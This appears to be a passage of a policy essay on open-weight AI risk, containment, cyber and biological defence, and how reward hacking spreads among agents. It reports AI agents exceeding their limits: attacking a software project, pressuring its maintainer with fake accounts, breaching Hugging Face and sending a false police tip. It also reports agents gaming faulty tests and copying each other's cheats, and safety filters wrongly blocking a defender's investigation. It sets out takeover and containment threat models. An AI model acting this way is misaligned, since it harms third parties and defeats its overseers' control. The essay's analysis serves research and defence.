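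It's unclear whether open models are catching up overall. In Mozilla's analysis, the length of task that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. Closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long, so open models would catch up in about eleven months if both trends continued. But the comparison of public and private benchmarks suggests the opposite, with a gap that has grown since January 2025.

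Unreleased models make the real gap longer than these figures, which count only from the day a closed model becomes public. If a laboratory finishes a model two months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it four months after the release, the measured lag is four months but the real one is six. But an unreleased model can't spread beyond its developer unless someone steals it, so the spread of stripped models depends on when the weights become public.

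Past lags are also a poor guide after a sudden advance. In April 2026 AISI recorded some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and cautioned that its estimated lag of four to seven months might not apply to them. In September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 was comparably strong at building complete cyberattacks.

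### Agents that broke their limits in 2026

Agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) broke their limits on real computer systems several times in 2026. In July, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its cyber safeguards. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes how the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted.

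When AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no part in the test, the model attacked just as often. This suggests that the attacks did not depend on the model treating everything as simulated. When AISI asked it separately about such an attack, it often described the attack as harmful, so its training had evidently taught it to recognise the harm but not to reliably avoid causing it.

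Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. One model had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, whose site marked it as spam. Nobody told the police for two months, according to Fortune, and the police called the delay unacceptable.

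In September, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access, which led to an eleven-day pause. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. It also requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* mentions OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission plans to investigate both OpenAI and Anthropic.

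These incidents caused little known harm, and they look more like an excessive drive to finish a task than an attempt to escape human control. Later models have also improved. In November, Help Net Security reported on tests that Anthropic ran in a deliberately weakened sandbox, or closed test environment. Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 per cent. But Mythos 5.2 also more often said it suspected it was in a test than other recent Claude models did, so it may behave worse in real use than in these tests.

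Open-weight models can violate their instructions too, as GLM-5.3 did in tests described in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that open release makes a loss of control more likely than closed release. They may be right about how often models violate their instructions, but a closed developer that discovers the problem can suspend or retrain its model for every customer at once, while Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, can only publish a better version and hope people switch to it.

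### When the owner is the problem

Some attackers already use AI agents that do as they are told. Axios reported in August that researchers at the security firm Dream had found that an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government used open-source agents. The agents could cause harm by following their instructions, and agents that followed them more reliably would have served the attackers better.

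An unrestrained owner could also be a government or company with its own leading model. The model might then need refusals that even its owner could not remove. The tampering problem is harder in this case because the owner has the weights, the chips and often the people who trained the model. An outsider would have to check the training and make sure that nobody changed the model afterwards.

Fixing one fault can make another worse. Training a model that strays from its instructions to follow them more strictly also makes it more useful to an owner who is under no restraint. If the developer instead trains the model to refuse orders it judges harmful, the model may reject legitimate orders, including an order to shut down.

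## Whether an unconstrained system can be contained

If an unconstrained system already exists and its owner can't or won't stop it, everyone else has to keep it from doing large-scale harm. Containment in this sense covers five measures, and publishing a model's weights affects each differently.

| Measure | What it involves | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Stopping anyone from building the system | Too late for this model, but possible for stronger successors |
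| Confinement | Keeping the system on computers its developer controls | Impossible for the model as a whole, though users can confine their own copies |
| Hardening | Protecting or repairing whatever the system could attack | Still possible |
| Detection and response | Finding a system that is causing harm and shutting it down | Possible for individual copies, but harder when they run on private computers |
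| Deterrence | Threatening the owner with punishment | Possible if others can identify the owner and the owner fears the punishment |

A treaty, a law or sabotage might stop a developer from building an unconstrained system, but none of them can undo its release. Confinement depends on the developer's own security, and it ends if the developer publishes the system. Epoch AI recounts how OpenAI's security failed when its system broke into Hugging Face by chaining several exploits (ways of taking advantage of software flaws).

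The size of the largest models limits who can run them, but only for a while. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the performance of frontier AI within a year.

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 14 experts, concludes that outsiders can partly detect an AI system operating beyond human control. An advanced agent has to run a large model for every step of its reasoning. Most of that computing happens at a small number of cloud companies, so traffic to those companies is the most reliable place to look. Monitoring this traffic is less useful when model weights are public, because an agent can then run entirely on its owner's machines and send no traffic to a cloud company. Odd behaviour, such as doing far more than a task requires, can also reveal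 a system. When Bollinger and colleagues wrote in June, they had no confirmed case of lost control to test their methods on.

An agent with authorised access may be harder to recognise as a threat. In one example, from December 2025, an Amazon coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. The agent was working inside its owner's network with the owner's approval, so its traffic alone might not have alarmed anyone.

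Once someone has found a dangerous system, a cloud company can close its account or the police can seize its server. A system that has spread around the world is much harder to stop. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND considered drastic responses, including a shutdown of the global internet, and concluded that existing tools may not work against such a system and could do great damage themselves. Governments therefore have a much better chance of stopping a system if they notice it early and have already agreed on what to do.

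Deterrence works on people, so it can't directly stop a model from carrying out an attack its owner never wanted. The owner may still take more care if a court could make them pay for the damage. Criminals who use a model without safeguards have less to fear if they operate from a country that won't extradite them.

Publishing a model affects hardening least, because hardening changes the targets and not the model. Hardening also works against every attacker, whether a criminal, a hostile state or an AI that no one controls. Much of the debate about containment is therefore about whether defenders, with help from AI, can harden enough targets in time.

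### Whether good AI can hold off bad AI

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wants society to speed up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers, such as vaccines, air filtration and secure software. Applied to unconstrained AI, the argument has four premises:

1. A dangerous AI will appear in a world that already has many other capable AIs.
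2. Most people who control those AIs would rather stop an attack than join it, and together they have far more money and computing power than the attacker.
3. Some technologies make defence cheaper compared with attack, and society can choose to develop them first.
4. With enough of these technologies in place, an attacker whose AI is no better than the defenders' cannot do irreparable harm.

If the premises hold, the world can survive some unconstrained systems without giving one authority control of all AI. Buterin considers such control dangerous too. In 2025 he used similar reasoning to criticise *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a misaligned superintelligence kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. He objected that the scenario lets the leading AI improve enormously while everyone else's defences hardly change.

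The argument for containment is much weaker if one system pulls far ahead during an intelligence explosion. The defenders might then have more computers but no AI able to understand the attack. Extra money and computing power could make up the difference against systems only slightly better than the defenders' own. Defensive technology might therefore protect people for some years but fail against a superintelligence.

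The AI researcher Steven Byrnes was more pessimistic in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022). Byrnes asks what happens if careful developers have obedient AGIs and a careless developer then loses control of a different AGI. Like Herd, Byrnes thinks that destroying things is generally easier than protecting them, and adds that an AGI that doesn't need food or clean air can use methods that would also ruin a human who tried them. The careful developers may not trust their own AGIs enough to give them weapons or let them act without approval. The most effective defences, such as seizing other people's computers before anything has happened, may also be illegal or politically unthinkable.

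Some of these handicaps are choices that a society could change in advance, for instance by deciding which systems a defensive AI may disconnect in an emergency without waiting for human approval. Not needing a habitable planet is also an advantage only for an AI that can keep its own machines running. Until robots can operate power stations and chip factories, an AI that destroys human society also destroys its own supply of electricity and spare parts.

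Otto and SammyDMartin argue that defenders must obey laws that attackers can ignore. They add that an AI might prepare a takeover for a long time without committing any crime, and that nobody would have the authority to stop it, even if its aims were obvious. Governments can reduce this handicap, as they have against ordinary hackers. In April 2021 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI, with a court's permission, had removed malicious code from hundreds of computers without asking their owners first. However, an American court has no such power over a computer in Russia or China, and an AI could do a lot of damage while a judge considered the request.

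Their other claim is that defenders must hold every field in which one defeat would allow a takeover. This is true as stated, but it matters only if such a field exists. Suppose an attacker has an independent 20 per cent chance of winning in each of four fields. If winning any one of them is enough for a takeover, the attacker succeeds 59 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8⁴). If a takeover requires winning all four, the chance is 0.16 per cent (0.2⁴).

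There is probably no single capability yet that would let an AI take control of humanity. An AI that could break into any computer could steal money and cause blackouts, but people would still run the power stations and could disconnect the machines. A pathogen could kill a great many people without giving anyone control over the survivors. In Otto and SammyDMartin's example, an AI escapes from its training environment, persuades someone to connect it to a weapon of mass destruction, and threatens humanity. That plan requires both hacking and persuasion, and it fails if the weapon's guards do their job, so defenders have several chances to stop it.

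The claim is more convincing about catastrophe than about takeover, because a single pathogen could cause a catastrophe. It would become more convincing about takeover if an attacker could use robots instead of human workers.

Where an attack does need several steps, Otto and SammyDMartin recommend layers of imperfect defences. If three independent layers each stop 70 per cent of attacks, only 2.7 per cent get past all three. But real layers may share a weakness, for example if they all run on the same software.

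Defenders also have advantages. Governments, banks and technology companies can buy far more computing power than almost any criminal. They can recruit staff openly and ask the public for help, and the police can demand records from a cloud company. Defenders can also use the best AI before most attackers can, as long as its developer keeps the weights private and chooses its first customers carefully.

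Anthropic used this advantage when it offered Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders through the Project Glasswing programme. According to Fasano and colleagues, the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit) in critical software. Their head start lasted about five months, until GLM-5.3 caught up.

### The defender's window

How much a head start is worth depends on how quickly defenders can use it. The defender's window is the time left over if they finish their repairs before attackers get the same capability:

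window = lag − (time to find + time to fix + time to install)

The lag is the time between when defenders can use a capability and when attackers can. A positive window means the repair is done before attackers have the capability, and a negative window shows how long the target stays exposed. Suppose the lag is six months (about 180 days), which is close to recent estimates for cyber skills. The other times are invented.

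| | Cloud service | Hospital device |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find the flaw | 30 days | 30 days |
| Time to fix it | 5 days | 60 days |
| Time to install the fix | 2 days | 275 days |
| Total | 37 days | 365 days |
| Window with a 180-day lag | +143 days | −185 days |

The cloud company repairs its own servers within a week of finding the flaw and has more than four months to spare. The hospital is exposed for about six months. Its device may need safety tests and a technician's visit, and the staff may not be able to switch it off while patients depend on it. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that even in ordinary offices, security teams often have to test a fix to avoid crashes, and many fixes require downtime.

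If developers waited another six months before publishing comparable weights, the hospital would be exposed for only five days. Cutting installation from 275 days to 90 would eliminate the exposure without delaying the release. A longer lag has the advantage of helping every defender at once, but faster repairs remain useful after the weights are public.

The lag can be shorter than the gap between release dates. A device maker that isn't in an early-access programme gets no head start from it, and someone who steals a closed model's weights doesn't have to wait for an open one. Criminals can also buy access to closed models from illegal resellers.

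Publishing a fix can also shorten the window, because it reveals where the flaw was. In the example, the manufacturer publishes the hospital device's fix on day 90. If an attacker already has a model that can turn a fix into an attack within two days, the device is exposed from day 92 until day 365, or 273 days instead of 185. The cloud company can avoid this problem by repairing its servers before it tells anyone about the flaw.

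The formula applies to one flaw at a time. Defenders can't repair a flaw they never find, and an attacker may need only one such flaw.

### Attack and defence in cybersecurity

Defenders found serious flaws at a record rate in 2026. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities that notable organisations published in June, more than three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that Linux kernel developers patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month of the autumn. These figures are encouraging if users install the repairs quickly, but until they do, the announcements give attackers a longer list of targets.

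Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes how engineers searched Firefox for flaws. They began with small experiments on the older Claude Opus 4.6, watching it work and adjusting their instructions. They then ran many jobs in parallel, each looking for flaws in a particular file. The engineers also had to discard reports of flaws they already knew about and track the new ones until someone had fixed them. More AI can speed up the search without speeding up these later steps as much.

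Attackers used to need weeks to exploit a published flaw. Anthropic cites a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant in which 16 of 25 such flaws took a month or more to exploit. Axios reports that Mythos Preview, working from published Windows fixes, produced its first demonstration of an attack within 31 minutes and eventually built eight distinct exploits, the slowest in about 5.7 hours.

That was a closed model with restricted access. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 could do something similar against Firefox. Mozilla publishes changes to the browser's code before the finished update reaches users, and the researchers gave the model only information already public when each version came out. GLM-5.3 built working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October.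 A user only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read a file on their computer.

Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12. No provider's safeguards interfered, although Ament and colleagues had described the work to the model as a security exercise. Firefox now releases updates weekly, which is faster than most software but slower than these attacks.

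Preparing the experiment was far more expensive than a single attack. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research, partly to build a realistic test environment. They spent a similar sum on Google's Chrome browser without producing a successful attack. All the attacks on the latest Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which repaired it in the next release. Their results show that attackers can quickly turn a published fix into an attack, but the researchers make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

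The evidence from real attacks is less clear. At the start of November, British officials said that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. The two statements are compatible because the attackers were mostly exploiting old kinds of weakness. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes how they used tools designed for security testing, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. Attackers reportedly used one such tool, Artex, to breach the European Commission in October.

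The NCSC said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The tools are also noisy and so easy to detect, although later versions may be stealthier. This supports Buterin's view that basic defences can stop many attackers who have good AI. But David Chismon, one of the agency's technology chiefs, expects attackers to benefit more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet reliable enough.

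Attacks can increase suddenly, as they did in Japan in 2026. The country's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, counts reports of personal data leaks caused by unauthorised access in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向*. It received 166 in April, 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October. The daily average rose from about 10 in September to about 52 in those 16 days. *Double Trouble* (2026), an article by Nippon.com staff, says that AI tools powered many of the attacks.

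The regulator's table doesn't distinguish AI-assisted attacks from others, so it can't show how much of the increase AI caused. It may also count one breach more than once, because a company and its contractor can both report the same event. A single attack on a popular contractor could produce many reports. But double counting would explain a fivefold rise only if it had suddenly become far more common in October.

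A more hopeful case involved PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70 per cent of websites. Researchers used OpenAI and Google models to find two critical flaws, and the PHP project shipped emergency fixes on 21 October, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). Word had leaked early, and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) says the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK found no reports of mass attacks.

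Those organisations made their sites harder to reach to protect themselves while they finished their repairs. A news site can do this for a few hours with little harm, but a hospital or a power company often can't. The flaw was widely known and affected most of the world's websites, but it did not lead to an immediate disaster. No mass attacks had been reported after five days, though some may have gone undetected, since a careful intruder could have stayed hidden.

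Hardening networks with today's methods may not be enough to stop the strongest models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network that was more secure than those in the institute's earlier tests and had no deliberate attack route. Both OpenAI models broke through in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same results. But if open-weight models keep trailing by about six months, anyone with enough computing power could have a similarly capable model around the middle of 2027.

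Some defences remove whole classes of flaws instead of repairing them one at a time. Formal verification, for example, proves mathematically that a program has a particular property, such as never reading memory it shouldn't. It used to be so slow that verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases it first had to repair bugs it found.

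A correct proof still holds when the attacker has a better AI, which is a great advantage over a defence that only seems hard to break. But it covers only the property someone chose to prove. One of Claude's results, for example, rules out certain memory errors for inputs up to a set size. An attacker might still steal an administrator's password or get in through another program that has no proof. The 123 libraries are also a tiny part of the world's software, and many hospital devices run code that nobody will replace for years.

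AI could also shorten the slowest part of the window. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a possible "self-healing network", in which organisations use AI agents to find and repair flaws in the software they run without waiting for its maker. A hospital could then protect an old device even if the manufacturer had gone out of business. The hospital would still have to make sure the repair didn't make the device unsafe, so it could not skip all the testing that makes installation slow today.

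Limits on closed models can slow defenders as well as attackers. When Hugging Face investigated the attack on its systems, it first tried closed models, but their safety filters misclassified the evidence as a request for help with an attack. It therefore turned to GLM-5.2, which also let it keep stolen passwords and other sensitive data on its own computers. fdaudens notes in *The Attack, the Defender and the Same AI Capability* that AI strengthened both sides of the incident. Closed developers could partly solve this problem by giving verified defenders versions with fewer filters, as Anthropic does with Mythos, but a small company under attack may not have time to apply.

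### Biology

Defenders can repair a computer remotely but can't update a human body in the same way, so a world that copes well with AI-assisted hacking could still be vulnerable to a pathogen. But even with good instructions, an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill to make one.

Hong and colleagues tested how much AI helps with that practical work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks related to working with viruses. About 5.2 per cent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

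So few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a real effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Combining the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the uncertainty range included no benefit and even a disadvantage. The trial is good evidence that the models of the time did not turn most beginners into competent virologists within a few weeks.

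Those models date from mid-2025, so they were more than a year old by December 2026. In cybersecurity, models went from stalling partway through a simulated attack to breaking into a hardened network in much less time than that. Progress in biology may be slower because laboratory practice takes time, but the trial can't show how much current models would help a novice. It is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills and might gain more from expert advice.

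The defender's window can be very short in biology because some defences can't be developed until the threat is known. In January 2020, scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus. Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine almost eleven months later, and vaccinating most of the population took longer still. At that speed, a six-month lag would be too short for defenders to have a vaccine ready, even if they learned about a new pathogen on the first day.

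Other protections don't depend on knowing the pathogen. Hospitals can stockpile masks, building owners can install better air filters, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can check who is ordering it and what they could make with it. Governments can put all of these in place before a capable model becomes public. Air filters also protect people from ordinary diseases, so they are worth buying even if nobody attempts an attack.

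## What follows when systems have different constraints

If one company that sells synthetic DNA checks its customers and another doesn't, someone planning an attack can order from the second. AI models raise the same problem because their developers disagree about what a model should refuse. Some people conclude that the most permissive developer endangers everyone. Others think having different rules protects freedom and helps people find out which ones work.

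### The laxest-system argument

The case for harm has four premises:

1. Capable systems differ in what they will do for a user.
2. Many users who get a refusal from one system move to a more permissive one.
3. The permissive system is nearly as useful to them.
4. The resulting harm falls on people who had no say in the matter.

If all four conditions hold, the most permissive capable system sets the level of risk for everyone, and a careful developer can do little to lower it.

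Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Simple techniques for getting past safeguards usually worked on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and failed on Claude.

A case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) illustrates the second premise. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, and ChatGPT refused. A few weeks later the user came back to edit a status report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead anyway. The campaign probably used Chinese models on local computers, according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026).

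Cybersecurity Dive reports that criminal and state-aligned hackers have turned to open-weight models to get around the guardrails on closed ones. John Hultquist of Google suggested that attackers also prefer to work where nobody can observe them, so a developer's monitoring may drive them away even when its model doesn't refuse their requests.

Whether the third premise holds depends on the task and the date. Shortly after Moonshot released Kimi 2.7 Code, Lawfare judged that open-weight models sped up the work of expert hackers but could not run a fully automated campaign on request. GLM-5.3 has since built working attacks on Firefox with little human help.

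The fourth premise makes the argument about more than which model people prefer. If a permissive model harmed only the people who chose it, they could switch to another. But patients can't protect themselves by switching models when someone else uses a permissive one to disable their hospital's computers.

### How much a strict rule prevents

A refusal can do some good even if most users find a substitute. Suppose 80 per cent of refused users move to a model that is 70 per cent as useful to them, and the rest give up. If harm is proportional to usefulness, 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so 56 per cent of the harm still happens and the strict rule prevents 44 per cent. In general:

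share prevented = 1 − (share who move × usefulness of the substitute)

| Share who move | Usefulness of the substitute | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 44% |
| 80% | 95% | 24% |
| 95% | 95% | 10% |
| 99% | 99% | 2% |

The share prevented approaches zero only when nearly everyone switches to a substitute that is nearly as good. A strong open-weight release can quickly improve the available substitute, and a cheap service that hosts the model for people without their own servers can increase the share of people who switch.

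The formula treats all users alike, so it probably overstates how much harm the strict rule prevents. The people who give up may be curious amateurs who would have done little damage. If they would have caused only 5 per cent of the harm, the determined users who move account for the other 95 per cent. At 70 per cent usefulness, those users still cause 66.5 per cent of the original harm, so the rule prevents about a third of it instead of 44 per cent.

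Some harms are also all-or-nothing. An attack that needs one particular skill succeeds or fails depending on whether the substitute model has enough of it, whereas a spammer with a model 70 per cent as good may just send fewer convincing messages. For such an attack, a strict rule may prevent all of the harm until a better open-weight model comes out, and none of it afterwards. The delay is still valuable if defenders use it to repair their systems.

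*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) examines a very different kind of restriction, but it gives some idea of how many people get around one. It uses browsing records from about 550,000 American internet users. Twenty-five states had passed laws requiring adult websites to check visitors' ages. Some sites, including Pornhub, responded by restricting access, while others ignored the laws. Of every 50 hours that people had spent on the restricted sites, 30 continued through software that hides a user's location, 10 moved to sites that ignored the laws, and 10 stopped.

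Visitors to those sites risked little and could switch for free. Someone who wants to replace a leading AI model may need expensive servers and technical skill, so restrictions could work better for AI. But a professional attacker has more reason to persist than someone looking for entertainment. Visitors also still spent most of their hours on the restricted sites. The equivalent in AI is tricking the strict model into helping, which better safeguards could make harder.

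Refusals that drive users away can also make misuse harder to detect. OpenAI learned about the campaign against Takaichi because the user kept using ChatGPT for paperwork, including a report with hashtags that OpenAI's researchers could trace to real posts. If ChatGPT's refusal had driven the user away, the campaign might still have run without OpenAI finding out.

The effect of one developer's rule also depends on other developers' rules. Suppose five equally good models could help with an attack. If four refuse, the attacker uses the fifth and loses nothing. If the fifth model's developer then adopts the same rule, none of the five will help. This last rule works only because the first four are in place, even though each of those looks useless on its own.

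### When systems with different limits work together

A permissive system might also change how stricter ones behave. Companies increasingly let their AI agents deal with agents from other companies. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes three settings: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations agree on shared rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. In the last two settings, interactions between agents can produce failures that no single organisation can control.

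In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether agents pick up cheating from one another. In 17 experiments, 20,111 agents worked on programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Agents were instructed not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass, for example with code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

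When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then gave teams a shared record of their members' work. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34 per cent of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

Some teams cheated without an example to follow, and 33 per cent of team members did so in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the agents' instructions saying that the system would accept code if it passed the visible tests.

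Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. But when the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, 70 per cent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those who had not. The difference almost disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

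These results are weaker evidence about systems from different developers. The first 14 experiments used a single OpenAI model, and Vaid did not put live agents from different developers on the same team. Vaid did show planted cheats to other models. Four more OpenAI models and two small open-weight ones cheated more often after seeing them, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

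*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a world of mixed developers. The researchers took code from small open-weight models that had learned to cheat in training and showed it to models from several other companies. Between almost none and about 85 per cent of the new answers contained the cheat, depending on the model and the number of examples. The highest rate came from an older Claude model, so the perfect record of Claude Opus 5.5 does not mean that Anthropic's models are generally immune. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 hardly ever copied the cheat. Several weaker models also rarely copied it, perhaps because they were unable to.

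So a permissive developer's model can lead a stricter developer's model to break its rules, but influence in the other direction is also possible. In Vaid's tests, when the record carried no labels, a warning from an honest agent in the team chat reduced cheating from 54 in 84 to 18 in 84. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite the warning. A strict model in a mixed team might therefore stop the spread if it warned the other agents early, but Vaid did not test this.

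Similar behaviour has appeared in larger and less controlled settings. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes 100 Google DeepMind agents that worked together on 71 open problems. One agent found a way to exploit a flaw in the system that checked their answers, and the method spread through a shared library and later through direct messages, although some agents objected. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that agents in OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face reasoned that they should carry on because their peers had already begun, though the strength of this effect is still unclear. Each group of agents came from a single developer, so agents can influence one another to misbehave even without having different constraints.

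### What varied rules make possible

When developers train their models under different rules, people can compare the results, which they could not do if every developer used the same training method. Two companies train their models differently, and Vaid observed that one company's model resisted cheating while the other's did not. Vaid suggests that training may explain part of the gap and proposes more comparisons of this kind. These comparisons are hard to interpret because the models also differ in many other ways.

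The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied polycentric governance, in which many centres of authority make their own rules. In the early 1970s she and her students compared the Indianapolis police with small departments in neighbouring communities. Reformers wanted to merge such departments, but the small ones generally served similar neighbourhoods as well as the Indianapolis police did, or better. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems whose users wrote and enforced their own rules, sometimes for centuries.

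The successful communities Ostrom studied had advantages that AI developers lack. Someone who took too many fish reduced their own future catch, and neighbours could often see them doing it. An AI company can profit while other people bear the harm, and altered copies of its model run on computers that nobody monitors. When Ostrom applied her ideas to climate change, she warned that independent rule-makers can cause "leakage", where strict limits in one place move polluting activity to another, which is the same problem as displacement between AI models.

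Variety also reduces the damage from a shared mistake. In *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, which funds decentralised AI projects, argues that many independent groups would test their systems more thoroughly than a single organisation would. Duettmann adds that large institutions tend to drift from their purpose and stifle progress, citing as an example the boards that approve research on human subjects.

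Whether having different constraints makes the world safer depends on how many developers have to be wrong before something terrible happens. Suppose ten developers each have a 5 per cent chance of adopting a badly mistaken rule. If they all share one rule, there is a 5 per cent chance that all ten are wrong. If they choose independently, they will almost never all be wrong, but the chance that at least one is wrong rises to 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

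When developers choose their constraints independently, people are much less likely to lose a valuable use of AI, because every developer would have to forbid it. Harmful uses are more likely to be permitted, however, because an attacker needs only one permissive developer.

Variety among models helped Hugging Face. When closed models blocked its investigation, it turned to GLM-5.2 and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says this is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It recommends that defenders choose and check a model they can run themselves before an attack.

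Open-weight models can also help people avoid censorship. Özcan and colleagues note that China's rules for generative AI emphasise control of content, and other governments could press their own companies to silence critics. A citizen who can run a foreign model at home doesn't need permission from their own government or the developer's. But censors can use open-weight models too. The operation against Takaichi was part of a much larger Chinese effort to suppress dissent at home and abroad, and that effort also relied on locally hosted models.

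Many differences between models harm nobody. A crime novelist may want graphic violence that a school would want to block. If both had to use a model with the same rules, one of them would get a worse product and no third party would be any safer.

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues against relying on restriction because it can displace demand. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, so many others depend on models they can download. If governments restrict those models and offer nothing in their place, Gomes expects demand to move to smuggled chips, foreign providers and tools that nobody audits. Some employees already seem to get around company bans. In a survey that Gomes cites, 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

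Defenders of the laxest-system argument also believe that users will move, but they conclude that permissive developers must become stricter. Gomes would rather give users less reason to leave, for instance through subsidised, monitored cloud services. The evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but not that the restrictions fail. In the illustration above, the rule still prevents 44 per cent of the harm even though four-fifths of users evade it. Gomes accepts that limits on access can reduce real risks, particularly from extreme capabilities.

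### Whether people can learn from the failures

Trying different rules is a good way to learn only if people can recover from the rules that fail. After its coding agent caused an outage, Amazon could restore the service and change what its agents were allowed to do. But open-weight models have "no undo button", as Özcan and colleagues put it, so developers can't recall them after release.

A clean record can be misleading when the feared event is rare but disastrous. If every release carried a 3 per cent chance of catastrophe, 100 releases in a row would still be harmless about 5 per cent of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰), so such a record can't confidently rule out an unacceptable risk. Newer models are also more capable than those the record covers. Özcan and colleagues warn that people may realise a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after its release.

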